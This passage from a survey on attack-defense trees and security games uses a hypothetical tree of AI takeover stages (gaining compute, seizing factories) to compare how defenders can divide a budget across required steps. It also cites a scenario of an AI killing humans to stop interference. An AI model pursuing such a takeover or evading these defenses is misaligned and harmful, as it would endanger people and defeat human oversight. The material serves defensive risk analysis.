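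That count leaves out guessing. No defense in the tree counters it, so it appears in none of the extracted pairs and never enters the program. Bob can therefore lose his password even if he stops every preventable attack. A takeover tree's count would also omit any plan that nobody knows how to stop, so an analyst should list such plans separately.

Kordy and Wideł give two other objectives. To limit the damage from the worst surviving attack, the program minimizes a variable I, with I ≥ zᵢ × impactᵢ for every attack. To make the cheapest surviving attack as expensive as possible, it maximizes a variable C, with C ≤ zᵢ × costᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) × (the total cost of all attacks) for every attack. The last term is large enough that defeated attacks place no real limit on C.

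The objectives can favor different defenses. The next table adds invented attacker costs to the defender prices already used for the example tree.

| Step | Defender's price to close it | AI's cost to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 10 |
| a2 | 2 | 20 |
| a3 | 2 | 40 |
| b | 5 | 50 |
| c1 | 1 | 10 |
| c2 | 2 | 30 |

The cheapest takeover is {a1, b, c1}, which costs the AI 70. With a budget of 2, the defender can close c1 or c2, and either choice stops three of the six attacks. A defender who only counts the attacks stopped has no reason to prefer either. But closing c1 raises the cost of the cheapest takeover to 90, while closing c2 leaves it at 70.

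The program assumes that every action succeeds and that no action appears twice in the tree. Its running time depends more on the tree's shape than on its size. In tests on random trees, one with 28 nodes had 8,191 attack strategies and took about 19 minutes to solve, while one with 500 nodes had 23 strategies and took a fraction of a second. Extracting the strategies took more than three hours for a tree with 80 nodes and only three strategies.

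### The front between defense spending and attack cost

The integer program has to be solved again for each budget. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) calculate the best result for every budget at once. In their model, the defender acts first, then the attacker sees which defenses are active and chooses the cheapest attack that still works. Each set of defenses therefore gives a pair of numbers, the defender's spending and the attacker's cost. One pair dominates another if the defender spends no more, the attacker spends no less, and at least one of the two numbers is strictly better for the defender. The pairs that no other pair dominates form the Pareto front.

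For trees without shared nodes, the calculation goes from the leaves to the root. At each node it combines every option for one child with every option for the others, then discards the dominated results. It always sums the defender's spending, but how it combines the attacker's costs depends on the node.

| Node | Attacker's cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack AND | sum | the attacker needs every child |
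| Attack OR | minimum | the attacker needs only one child |
| Attack with a countermeasure | sum | the attacker must carry out the step and defeat the countermeasure |
| Defense AND | minimum | defeating any one part is enough |
| Defense OR | sum | the attacker must defeat every active part |
| Defense with a counterattack | minimum | the attacker defeats the defense directly or uses the counterattack |

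In the example tree, every step starts with two options. For c1 they are (0, 10), where the defender spends nothing and the AI pays 10, and (1, ∞), where the defender spends 1 and closes the step. Stage C combines c1 and c2 at an OR node, which gives four pairs:

- closing neither gives (0, 10)
- closing c1 gives (1, 30)
- closing c2 gives (2, 10)
- closing both gives (3, ∞)

The pair (2, 10) drops out because (0, 10) achieves the same for nothing. The other stages work the same way.

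| Stage | Pareto front |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 10), (2, 20), (4, 40), (6, ∞) |
| B | (0, 50), (5, ∞) |
| C | (0, 10), (1, 30), (3, ∞) |

The root is an AND node, so the defender's costs and the AI's costs are each summed across its children. Of the 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, only three are undominated: (0, 70), (1, 90) and (3, ∞). If the defender spends nothing, a takeover costs the AI 70. Spending 1 on c1 raises that to 90, and spending 3 on c1 and c2 makes a takeover impossible within the model.

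The front also gives the least the defender must spend against an AI with known resources. If the AI has fewer than 70 units, the defender needs to spend nothing. If it has at least 70 but fewer than 90, 1 unit is enough. If it has 90 or more, the defender needs to spend 3.

### When partial hardening is worth buying

With these costs, closing c1 alone helps only if the AI can spend 70 units but not 90, because its other route through C costs 20 units more. A highly capable AI might find the extra 20 trivial.

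A defender who hardens only part of an OR stage also has to follow the attacker's order of preference. In stage A, closing a1 raises the stage's cost from 10 to 20, and then closing a2 raises it to 40. Closing a2 and a3 but not a1 costs the defender 4 units and leaves the stage's cost at 10. In a similar case from Fedorov's (2025) master's thesis, *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata*, a data thief needs a decryption key and also someone's credentials, which the thief can get in four ways. Training staff against phishing costs the defender 15 but leaves the lowest attack cost at 40, because another way of getting credentials costs the same as phishing. Storing the key offline costs 30 and makes the attack impossible.

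No partial defense of stage A is on the front of the example tree. Closing a1 costs 2 and makes a takeover cost 80, whereas closing c1 costs less and makes a takeover cost more. Closing both costs 3 and makes a takeover cost 100, but 3 units is enough to block stage C completely.

A counterattack changes this. Suppose the AI can disable the defense of c1 for 25 units, perhaps by bribing the people who run it. Closing c1 and c2 no longer blocks stage C. The AI can pay 10 + 25 = 35 to get through it, so the cheapest takeover costs 10 + 50 + 35 = 95. The front becomes:

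| Defender spends | Defenses | Cheapest takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70 |
| 1 | c1 | 90 |
| 3 | a1 and c1 | 100 |
| 5 | b | impossible |

With 3 units, the defender now does better to split the money between two OR stages than to spend it all on C. With 5 units, closing the narrow required stage is best. If nobody can close b, the next points on the front are (5, 120) and (6, ∞). The first closes a1, a2 and c1, and the second closes all three routes through A, the widest stage.

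Partially hardening a wide stage makes sense only when a complete block is too expensive or unavailable. Even then, it helps only if the attacker's next route costs noticeably more and the extra cost could put the attack beyond the attacker's means.

### Shared steps and running times

The leaf-to-root calculation also double-counts the attacker's costs when one step serves two purposes. Copae and colleagues show this on a tree for stealing money from a bank account, either with a stolen card at a cash machine or through online banking. Phishing can provide both the username and the password. If the calculation treats it as two separate actions, the front is (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165). If one phishing attack provides both, the front is (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140). A defender with 20 units who used the first front would wrongly conclude that no defense was worth buying.

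For trees with shared steps, Copae and colleagues use a binary decision diagram that places all the defenses before any of the attack steps, because the attacker can see the defenses before acting. The calculation works backward from the diagram's two end nodes. At each attack step, it keeps the cheaper option between skipping the step and paying for it. At each defense, it adds the defense's price to the options that include buying it, merges them with the options that don't, and discards dominated pairs.

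In tests on random trees with 300 to 325 nodes, the leaf-to-root method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams took about a thousand seconds. Checking every combination of attacks and defenses took close to 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. No method can be fast in every case, because the number of points on the front can double with each added defense, reaching 1,024 with ten defenses. The front for the bank theft had only three points.

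### Damage from attacks that fall short

Dewri and colleagues' scores included damage done on the way to the target, but the integer program and the Pareto front treat an attack as harmless unless it reaches the root. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) assign damage to intermediate nodes as well. In their example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door and planting a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000 of damage, because it also destroys a robot. Forcing the door alone costs 2 units and does $10,000 of damage without stopping production.

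They look for the most damage an attacker can do within a given budget, the lowest-cost way to do a given amount of damage, and the full set of best trade-offs between cost and damage. Even the basic yes-or-no version is NP-complete, because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most value under a weight limit. The usual calculation also fails, because an attack that looks poor at one node may do more damage further up the tree. For trees without shared nodes, they fix this by also recording whether each attack has reached the current node. On a tree with 22 basic steps for a system that tracks giant pandas in a reserve, this took 0.044 seconds, compared with 34 hours for checking every attack.

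Counting partial damage can change where to defend first. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga also analyzed an adapted version of Dewri and colleagues' data-server network, in which exploiting LICQ was the required step. The cheapest attack on their Pareto front exploits a buffer overflow on the file-transfer server at the edge of the network and never reaches the data server. Every more expensive attack on the front includes it, and they conclude that it is the most important attack to defend against.

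The example tree has the same problem. Closing c1 and c2 for 3 units prevents a takeover, but the AI can still obtain computing power and seize factories. If losing the factories would itself be a disaster, closing b for 5 units may be the better choice, since it prevents both outcomes.

### Tampering with a power meter

The most detailed application is *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters* (Fila and Wideł, 2019). Fila is the same person as the Kordy of the integer program. The attacker is an engineering student who wants to lower his electricity bill by reprogramming the meter in his apartment. He can do it himself with unauthorized software, get a technician to do it, or take a job as a technician with the electricity company. The tree has 68 nodes and 33 possible attacks.

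All of the attacks require physical access to the meter, but the meter is in the student's own home and the tree contains no countermeasure for that step. The company has to defend the three routes instead. Fila and Wideł used an adapted version of the integer program to find the best defenses for three budgets.

| Budget (euros) | Defenses that stop the most attacks | Defenses that make the cheapest surviving attack most expensive |
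|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | authentication for changes to the meter's settings; background checks on new staff (29 of 33 stopped) | less staff information online; less staff information in the trash; background checks (14 euros) |
| 30,000 | the same, plus less staff information online (31 of 33 stopped) | the same, plus warnings to staff about social engineering (14 euros) |
| 40,000 | authentication, background checks, and less staff information online and in the trash (33 of 33 stopped) | the same four defenses (no attack possible) |

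The four defenses in the bottom row form the complete defense, which costs 33,120 euros and blocks every route at a required step. Authentication for changes costs 13,600 euros and blocks a step that every version of the do-it-yourself route needs. The technician route requires background information on employees, which the student can get in three ways, and the company blocks all three. Background checks cost only 320 euros and also stop him from getting hired as a technician.

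Password protection for connecting to the meter also costs 13,600 euros, but it isn't in any of the recommended sets. The student can get around it by extracting the password from the hardware, guessing it by brute force, or getting it from a technician.

For budgets below 40,000 euros, the two objectives lead to very different results. Stopping 29 of the 33 attacks leaves some that cost the student nothing, such as coercing a technician. Maximizing the cost of the cheapest remaining attack rules out every free attack, but the resulting 14-euro minimum would hardly deter anyone. Against the 30,000-euro set of defenses chosen this way, the student can buy an optical probe for 71.20 euros and succeed with an estimated probability of 64%. Against the defenses that stop 31 attacks, his best chance is 10%. The 30,000-euro set also includes staff warnings that add 1,500 euros without raising the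 14-euro minimum. A Pareto front would have excluded that option, but the integer program only keeps spending within the budget and does not minimize it.

### If the costs are guesses

The numbers on the leaves are guesses, as researchers in the field largely accept, so the precise results may mean little. Fila and Wideł write that exact values "can almost never be provided". They asked seven people with roughly the student's expertise to estimate the attacker's values, averaged the probabilities, and usually resolved differences in the other estimates through discussion. They left open how sensitive the recommended defenses are to errors in these values. Copae and colleagues also leave uncertainty out of their model.

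In *QuADTool*, Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024) used part of the power-meter model to measure how errors grow from the leaves of the tree to its root. With exact inputs, the attack had about a 46% chance of success. When they replaced each input with an estimate from 1,000 simulated trials, accurate to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, the result became a range from 33.6% to 57.7%, with only about 77% confidence. They calculated that a tree five levels deep, with 95% confidence at every leaf, would have about 44% confidence at the root. Nobody can run 1,000 trials of a step in an AI takeover, so the uncertainty there would be much larger.

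Other researchers have looked for ways to handle poor data. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) lets analysts enter values for intermediate nodes, since data often exist for those and not for the leaves. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) replaces each single value with a range of values, each rated by how possible it is. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) describes the simplest approach, which is to give each leaf a lower and an upper bound and run the calculation on both.

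Suppose each of the AI's costs in the original example tree, without the counterattack, could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the stated value. The cheapest takeover then costs between 35 and 105 if the defender spends nothing, and between 45 and 135 if the defender closes c1. Closing c1 adds the difference between the costs of c2 and c1, which could be from 0 to 40. Closing a1 instead could add from 0 to 25, so a defender with 2 units can't be sure which is the better choice.

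These errors don't affect the complete block, because closing c1 and c2 stops every takeover in the tree, whatever the AI's costs are. Which complete block is cheapest depends only on the defender's own prices, which defenders can estimate more easily than an AI's costs. The objection therefore counts mainly against partial hardening. A complete block works only if the tree lists every route through the stage and each defense actually closes its step.

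## Dividing a budget when defenses only lower the odds

Many defenses make a step less likely to succeed without blocking it completely. Identity checks catch only some of the people who open accounts under false names, and a guard notices only some intruders. A defender who has only such defenses can't buy a complete block, so they have to compare probabilities.

The best division of the budget then depends mainly on how fast the returns to spending fall. If every extra unit cuts the attacker's chance by the same proportion, the defender should spend the whole budget on the narrowest required stage. If later units cut it by a smaller proportion, a defender with enough money should fund several required stages.

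### When every unit cuts the odds by the same proportion

*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who moves through a network one step at a time toward a target. Spending x on a step reduces its chance of success to exp(−x). An undefended step always succeeds, and each unit of spending cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was. After the defender spends the money, the attacker takes the path with the highest chance of success.

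The attacker's chances of passing each step multiply along a path, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So if the defender spends a total of T units on the steps of a path, the attacker gets through with probability exp(−T), however the defender divides them.

Proposition 2 in the paper shows how to divide a budget B when the smallest cut, the blocking set with the fewest steps, has N steps. It is optimal to spend B/N on each of those steps and nothing elsewhere. The attacker's chance of success is then exp(−B/N).

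The proof first shows that no other division can do better. Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, guarantees that a graph whose smallest cut has N steps contains N paths from start to target with no step in common. Money spent on one of these paths doesn't protect the others, so at least one path gets B/N or less, and an attacker who takes it succeeds with probability at least exp(−B/N).

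Spending equally on each step of the cut reaches this limit. Every path includes at least one step of the cut, because otherwise removing the cut would leave that path open. With B/N units on each step of the cut, every path therefore has at least B/N units on it and succeeds with probability at most exp(−B/N). Dividing the budget unequally within the cut would be worse, because one of the N separate paths would then have less than B/N.

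In the example tree, each path is a minimal attack and the smallest cut is {b}, so N = 1. The table shows the effect of using a budget of 6 in different ways.

| How the defender spends 6 units | Units on each minimal attack | AI's chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on b | 6 | exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 |
| 3 each on c1 and c2 | 3 | exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 |
| 2 each on a1, a2 and a3 | 2 | exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 |
| 1 on each of the six steps | 3 | exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 |

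Spending equally on all six steps leaves the AI with about 20 times the chance of success it has when the whole budget goes to b. The AI uses only one of the a's and one of the c's, so it faces only three of the six units of defense.

The optimum isn't always unique. If stage B consisted of two required steps with one route each, the defender could divide the 6 units between them in any way and still keep the AI's chance of success at exp(−6). So a defender who suspects that one step has a hidden way around it could spend some of the budget on the other without raising that chance.

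*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for Cut-The-Rope, a different game in which the defender guards points on an attack graph. The best strategy is to guard a cut that contains as few points as possible.

### What the theorem assumes

Abdallah and colleagues extend the theorem to steps that might fail even when undefended, provided that the steps' starting chances of success multiply to the same number along every path. Without that condition, the smallest cut can be the wrong place to spend. Suppose nobody can defend b, so the smallest usable cut is {c1, c2}, and suppose a2 and a3 each have only a 10% chance when undefended, while all the other steps are certain to succeed. A defender who spends one unit each on c1 and c2 leaves the AI a 37% chance. Spending both units on a1 leaves it 14%, because its other routes through stage A have at most a 10% chance.

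A unit of money must also buy the same protection at every step. *Morshed* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this by giving each step a sensitivity, which is higher for steps that are easier to defend. Suppose the prices for closing steps in the example tree (2 for each of the a's, 5 for b, 1 for c1 and 2 for c2) only reduce the AI's chance of getting through a step to 37%. Reducing its chance of getting through a whole stage to 37% then costs 6 units for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. The best use of the budget of 6 is to spend it all on C, with 2 units on c1 and 4 on c2, which leaves the AI a 14% chance. Spending it all on b leaves 30%. As with complete blocks, the money should go to the cheapest cut rather than the smallest.

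The theorem applies to a defender with only one target to protect. Suppose a takeover counts as a loss of 1, and an AI that gets through stage A causes a loss of 0.5, in addition to the loss from any takeover that follows. Spending all 6 units on b doesn't reduce the harm from stage A and leaves an expected loss of 0.50. The best division spends about 4.6 units on the three a's and 1.4 on b, for an expected loss of 0.16.

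The attacker also gets only one try, because if any step fails, the defenders detect it and remove it from the network. Without that rule, an AI with a chance of exp(−6) per attempt would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

Width matters more if the AI can switch routes after a failure. If it can try every route through a stage once, spending 1 unit on each of the six steps leaves it a 17% chance of takeover, up from 5% when it can't switch. Spending the whole budget on b leaves it a 0.25% chance whether or not it can switch, because b has no alternative.

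*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies attackers who can retry a step until it locks them out and can change routes at any time. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the steps, and success is worth less to the attacker the longer it takes. In one example, the attacker can take a slow route that is certain to work and is worth 0.082, or a quicker first step that opens up 20 further options, each with a 10% chance of success. With only one of those options, the quick route would be worth about 0.03, but with all 20 the attack is worth 0.177. A defender who compared complete paths one at a time would wrongly expect the attacker to take the slow route.

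When the required steps come in a fixed order, Tan and colleagues found a fast way to compute the attacker's best plan, and from it the defender's best division of the delay. They proved that the attacker's problem becomes NP-hard if some of the steps can happen in any order, as the stages of a takeover might.

The theorem also assumes that the graph shows every route, that defenses don't fail together, and that the attacker can't respond by trying harder.

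### When each extra unit does less

The theorem largely depends on the function exp(−x). Abdallah and colleagues justify it as a common choice in security economics, but don't support it with measurements. The first unit spent on a step lowers its chance of success by 63 percentage points and the second by only 23, so returns diminish in absolute terms. But each unit cuts the chance by the same proportion, which is what matters when chances are multiplied together.

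A constant proportion would suit a series of independent checks that each miss the same share of attempts. If the defender buys the most effective measures first, each further unit of spending removes a smaller proportion, and a simple function for the chance of success is 1/(1 + x), where x is the number of units spent. The first unit halves that chance, the next halving takes 2 more units, and the one after that takes 4.

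The best division follows from a short calculation. Let w be a stage's width and S the total spent on it. The AI takes the best route, so the defender should spend equally on all of them, which puts x = S/w on each. Write p(x) for the chance that a step succeeds and f(x) = −ln p(x) for how far spending x has lowered the logarithm of that chance. A takeover needs all three stages, so its probability is a product of three p's, and its logarithm falls by

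f(S_A / 3) + f(S_B) + f(S_C / 2).

The defender wants this sum to be as large as possible. An extra unit spent on a stage raises the sum by f′(x)/w, because the unit has to cover w routes and each gets only 1/w of it. If this value were higher in one stage than in another that has money, the defender could gain by moving money between them. At the optimum, f′(x)/w is therefore equal across all funded stages, and no unfunded stage has a higher value. (The argument requires that f′ does not rise with spending.)

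With exp(−x), f′(x) is always 1, so an extra unit is worth 1/3 in stage A, 1 in B and 1/2 in C, no matter how much the defender has already spent. The whole budget therefore goes to B, which is the same result the min-cut theorem gives.

With 1/(1 + x), an extra unit is worth 1/(w + S), so w + S must be the same for every funded stage. The three widths add up to 6 and the budget is 6, so w + S is 12/3 = 4 for each stage. The defender spends 1 unit on A, 3 on B and 2 on C. The AI's chance of takeover is then 3/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or about 0.094.

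| Units spent on A, B and C | Chance of takeover with exp(−x) | Chance of takeover with 1/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 (all on b) | 0.0025 | 0.143 |
| 3, 1, 2 (1 on each step) | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.013 | 0.094 |

Spending equally on every step gives the most money to the widest stage, where it does the least good. With 1/(1 + x), even this equal split beats putting everything on b.

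The best division also depends on the size of the budget. The next table gives it for several budgets when the function is 1/(1 + x).

| Budget | A | B | C | Chance of takeover | Chance if all goes on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.143 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 60 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

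A defender with 1 unit or less should spend it all on b. Stage C is worth funding only once the budget exceeds 1 unit, and stage A only once it exceeds 3. With a very large budget, the three stages get almost equal amounts. The single step b still gets far more than any one route through A or C, because the defender has to split the money for each of those stages among several routes.

Nobody has measured how spending affects the steps of an AI takeover, so a defender has to choose without knowing which function is closer to the truth. If both seem equally likely, spending all 6 units on b gives an average takeover risk of 7.3%, while spending 1, 3 and 2 gives 5.3%. Spreading the money does better on average because concentrating it lowers the risk by only about 1 percentage point under one function and raises it by about 5 points under the other.

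This advantage can disappear if the AI can try every route through a stage once, rather than getting a single try. Under 1/(1 + x), the 1, 3, 2 division then leaves the AI an 18% chance of success, while spending everything on b leaves it 14%. With 60 units, spreading the budget is better again, leaving a 0.3% chance compared with 1.6%.

Setup costs also favor concentrating the budget on one step. Suppose the first 3 units spent on any step only pay for hiring and equipment, and the function 1/(1 + x) applies to spending beyond that. Putting 6 units on b leaves the AI a 25% chance. Dividing them 1, 3 and 2 across the steps has no effect, because no step receives more than its setup cost. Closing a step completely is the extreme case, because spending less than the full price has no effect.

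### Three layers of defense against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to events that could kill everyone. They describe three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. A threat has to get past all three, so the layers correspond to the required stages of an attack tree. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

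p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Halving any of the three factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes by asking which factor the defender can halve the most times with the available money. Comparing absolute changes can mislead, because lowering g from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the risk of extinction by only 11%, while lowering c from 0.2 to 0.1 halves it.

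They expect that a factor close to 100% will often be hard to halve. A layer can therefore be required and still be a poor place to spend. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one, and there may be little anyone can do about that by then. They would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

They recommend funding all three layers if each has a decent chance of stopping the threat, because the cheap improvements in any one layer eventually run out. They add that funding all three is usually best only when the total budget is fairly large.

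Their halving test gives the same answer as the calculation for the example tree. With 1/(1 + x), the first halving takes 1 unit for B, 2 for C and 3 for A, because the defender has to halve the AI's chance on every route through a stage. The second halving of B takes 2 more units. A defender with 6 units can halve B twice and C once, using 5 units. The last unit does the most good in A, where it cuts the AI's chance of success by a quarter, compared with a fifth in B or C. The totals are again 1 unit for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

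The three-layer model doesn't represent separate routes within a layer, so its users have to include width in the price of a halving. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between layers. Their example is traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow the spread of the disease but also slow research on a treatment.

One risk they classify is an AI that improves rapidly and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. They expect such a risk to grow in one or a few large jumps, which leaves few chances to respond but makes blocking any of those jumps very valuable. They also point out that someone trying to reach every survivor can anticipate plans for survival. Shelters might therefore reduce e much less against such an AI than after an asteroid strike.

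### How people divide a defense budget

People with security budgets to divide may not follow any of these rules. One reason is that people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Economists often describe this with a function proposed by Drazen Prelec, in which a person perceives a true probability p as

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α].

If α is 1, the person perceives probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. Abdallah and colleagues combined this function with their model of attack graphs. When spending x reduces a step's true chance of success to exp(−x), the defender perceives the chance as exp(−x^α). For α below 1, the first units spent on a step look more effective than later ones, although each unit actually reduces the chance by the same proportion.

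In the example tree with a budget of 6, a defender with α = 0.5 would spend about 1.1 units on A, 3.3 on B and 1.6 on C. Compared with spending it all on b, this raises the risk of takeover from 0.25% to 1.2%, but the defender perceives a drop from 8.6% to 3.6%. Abdallah and colleagues proved that a defender with α below 1 will never consider it optimal to spend only on the smallest cut if the graph also contains a larger cut that shares no steps with it.

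The biased division is close to the 1, 3, 2 division that is best when returns diminish. An observer who sees a defender spread money this way can't tell whether the defender is misjudging probabilities or correctly accounting for diminishing returns.

*Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) tested how people divide a budget. The study analyzed 87 students at Purdue University. Each student had 24 units to spend on the steps of a network and played ten rounds on each of five networks. A computer attacker saw the student's choices and took the weakest path. The students' pay depended on whether they had stopped the attack in randomly chosen rounds.

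Three of the networks had the same layout and differed only in the effect of spending. In each network, two paths led to the target, each with two steps of its own and one step that both paths shared.

| Network | Chance that x units on a step stop the attack | Best spending on the shared step | Students who spent all 24 units there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 − exp(−x/18.2) | 24 | 26.4% |
| Orange | 1 − exp(−x/31.1) | 24 | 16.1% |
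| Yellow | (x/70)^0.4 | 15.64 | 13.8% |

In the Red network, putting every unit on the shared step limits the attacker's chance of success to 27%, while dividing the units equally among the five steps leaves it at 45%. Most students spread at least some of their units, although by the theorem they should have put them all on the shared step.

Spreading the budget works better in the Yellow network, because the first units spent on each step greatly lower the attacker's odds. The best division leaves the attacker a 26% chance, an equal division leaves 28%, and putting everything on the shared step leaves 35%. Students who always concentrated their budget did worse there than if they had divided it equally without considering the network.

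Distorted probabilities explain only part of this behavior. In the Red network, a student with α = 0.5 should still spend about 17 units on the shared step. About 40% of the students spent less there than even a very low α could justify, and the same was true in the Orange and Yellow networks. In the Blue network, defending one step was useless at any α, but 46% of the students spent an average of more than 1 unit on it.

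Woods and colleagues identified two other habits. One is naive diversification, a tendency to divide money evenly among the available options. Students who did this more in the Blue network spent less on the shared step in all three networks that had one. The other habit is a preference for stopping the attack early or late along its path, even though the students learned the result all at once and the timing didn't affect their pay.

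The evidence for distorted probabilities is weaker. The researchers estimated each student's α from a separate task in which the student, as the attacker, chose between two paths. Students with a higher α spent more on the shared step in the Red and Orange networks, but the correlations were modest (0.26 and 0.23). After they controlled for the other habits and for differences between the students, the effect was clear in the Yellow network, weak in the Orange and not statistically significant in the Red. In the Green network, which had two separate paths of different lengths, α had the opposite effect to the one predicted. A second estimate of α, based on choices between lotteries, did not correlate significantly with the first. The researchers suspect that their measure partly reflects cognitive ability.

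*Morshed*, by Abdallah and colleagues, reports similar behavior among 145 students, who also had 24 units and ten rounds per network. In a network with one critical step, 27% put everything on it. In another network, 29% correctly spent nothing on a step that was never worth defending. Practice helped a little, raising average spending on the critical step by about 1 unit over the ten rounds.

Security professionals might do better than students, but both teams doubt the difference would be large. They cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in various fields. Only one of those studies found that the professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts.

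Several defenders can waste more money than one. Abdallah, Woods and Cason (2026), in *Selfish or Malicious*, study systems in which each defender protects only some of the assets, some defenders misjudge probabilities, and others are malicious insiders trying to maximize the total loss. Their study is theoretical, with calculations for four real-world systems. They found that the inefficiency caused by bias and malice grows exponentially with the security budget.

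Abdallah and colleagues (2020) show how this can happen even without malice. In one example, an attacker has to pass through a chain of assets, each with its own defender, and nearly all of the possible loss is at the first asset. Together, the defenders would do best to spend their whole budget B on the step into that asset, which would multiply the total loss by exp(−B). But each defender may spend only on the step into their own asset. With many defenders, the first step then gets almost none of the budget, and the total loss can approach exp(B) times the loss under the best joint plan, or about 400 times for a budget of 6. The ratio grows with the budget because a larger budget, spent well, would have prevented more of the loss. Governments and AI companies could waste money in the same way if each protected only its own part of a takeover tree.

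Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, describe a solver that does this calculation when the defender chooses from a list of security controls and the attacker then takes the best path. The solver uses logarithms to turn the product of chances along a path into a sum. It typically solves graphs with 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

They also gave the task to large language models, using seven attack graphs with 6 to 30 nodes based on real threats such as ransomware. The models often came close to the solver's answer when the graph was small and the prompt spelled out its structure. They were less reliable on more complex graphs, and small changes in wording could alter how they ranked the options. When the researchers labeled a poor strategy "optimal", the models rated it much higher. A defender who asks a language model to divide a budget should therefore check its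 answer with a solver.

All these experiments and tests used attackers that followed a fixed rule. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people instead defend a six-node attack graph for 40 rounds against an AI attacker that learns as it plays.

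## Committing to a defense the attacker can observe: Stackelberg security games

A defender with too few guards to cover every route can assign them at random. The attacker may learn how often each route is guarded but doesn't know which routes are guarded today. Defending only part of a wide stage then has some value, even against an attacker who always takes the best route available.

Game theorists treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced such games in 1934 to study competition between two firms. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) uses a small game to show that going first can be an advantage. If both players choose at the same time, the leader gets a payoff of 3. If the leader commits to an option that would be a mistake when choosing simultaneously, the follower changes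 its response and the leader gets 4. Committing to a coin toss between the two options raises the leader's average payoff to 4.5.

### Targets, coverage and payoffs

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has m guards to protect a larger number of targets. The defender chooses a coverage probability for each target, which is the share of the time it has a guard. These probabilities sum to at most m. The attacker learns them and then attacks one target.

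Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is guarded when attacked and one for each player if it is unguarded. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the attacked target is guarded, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if it is unguarded. If the target is guarded half the time, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10, and the defender's is −7.5. These payoffs don't depend on whether other targets are guarded.

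The attacker's best response is the target with the highest expected payoff. If several targets tie, most models assume that the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Under that assumption, the defender's best coverage and the attacker's best response to it form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is reasonable because the defender can usually break the tie by guarding its preferred target very slightly less.

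A survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), gives an example with two guards and four targets.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −5 | −10 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### Finding the best coverage

Kiekintveld and colleagues write the defender's problem as an integer program. Let cₜ be the coverage of target t, D(t) the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses t, and E(t) the attacker's. The variable zₜ is 1 for the target under attack and 0 for the others, and M is a very large number. The program maximizes d subject to these constraints:

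1. Σₜ zₜ = 1
2. 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every target, and Σₜ cₜ ≤ m
3. d ≤ D(t) + (1 − zₜ)M, for every target
4. 0 ≤ e − E(t) ≤ (1 − zₜ)M, for every target

The left half of constraint 4 makes e at least as large as the attacker's payoff at every target. The right half makes e equal to the attacker's payoff at the attacked target, so that target must be a best response. Constraint 3 limits d to the defender's payoff at the attacked target and has no effect for the other targets because M is large.

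A faster method works if guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, as in the table. This method, which Kiekintveld and colleagues call ORIGAMI, adds coverage to the most attractive targets until the attacker is indifferent between them. It works as follows on the four-target example.

1. Sort the targets by what they offer the attacker without a guard. Target 4 comes first with 10, then target 3 with 4, target 2 with 2 and target 1 with 1.
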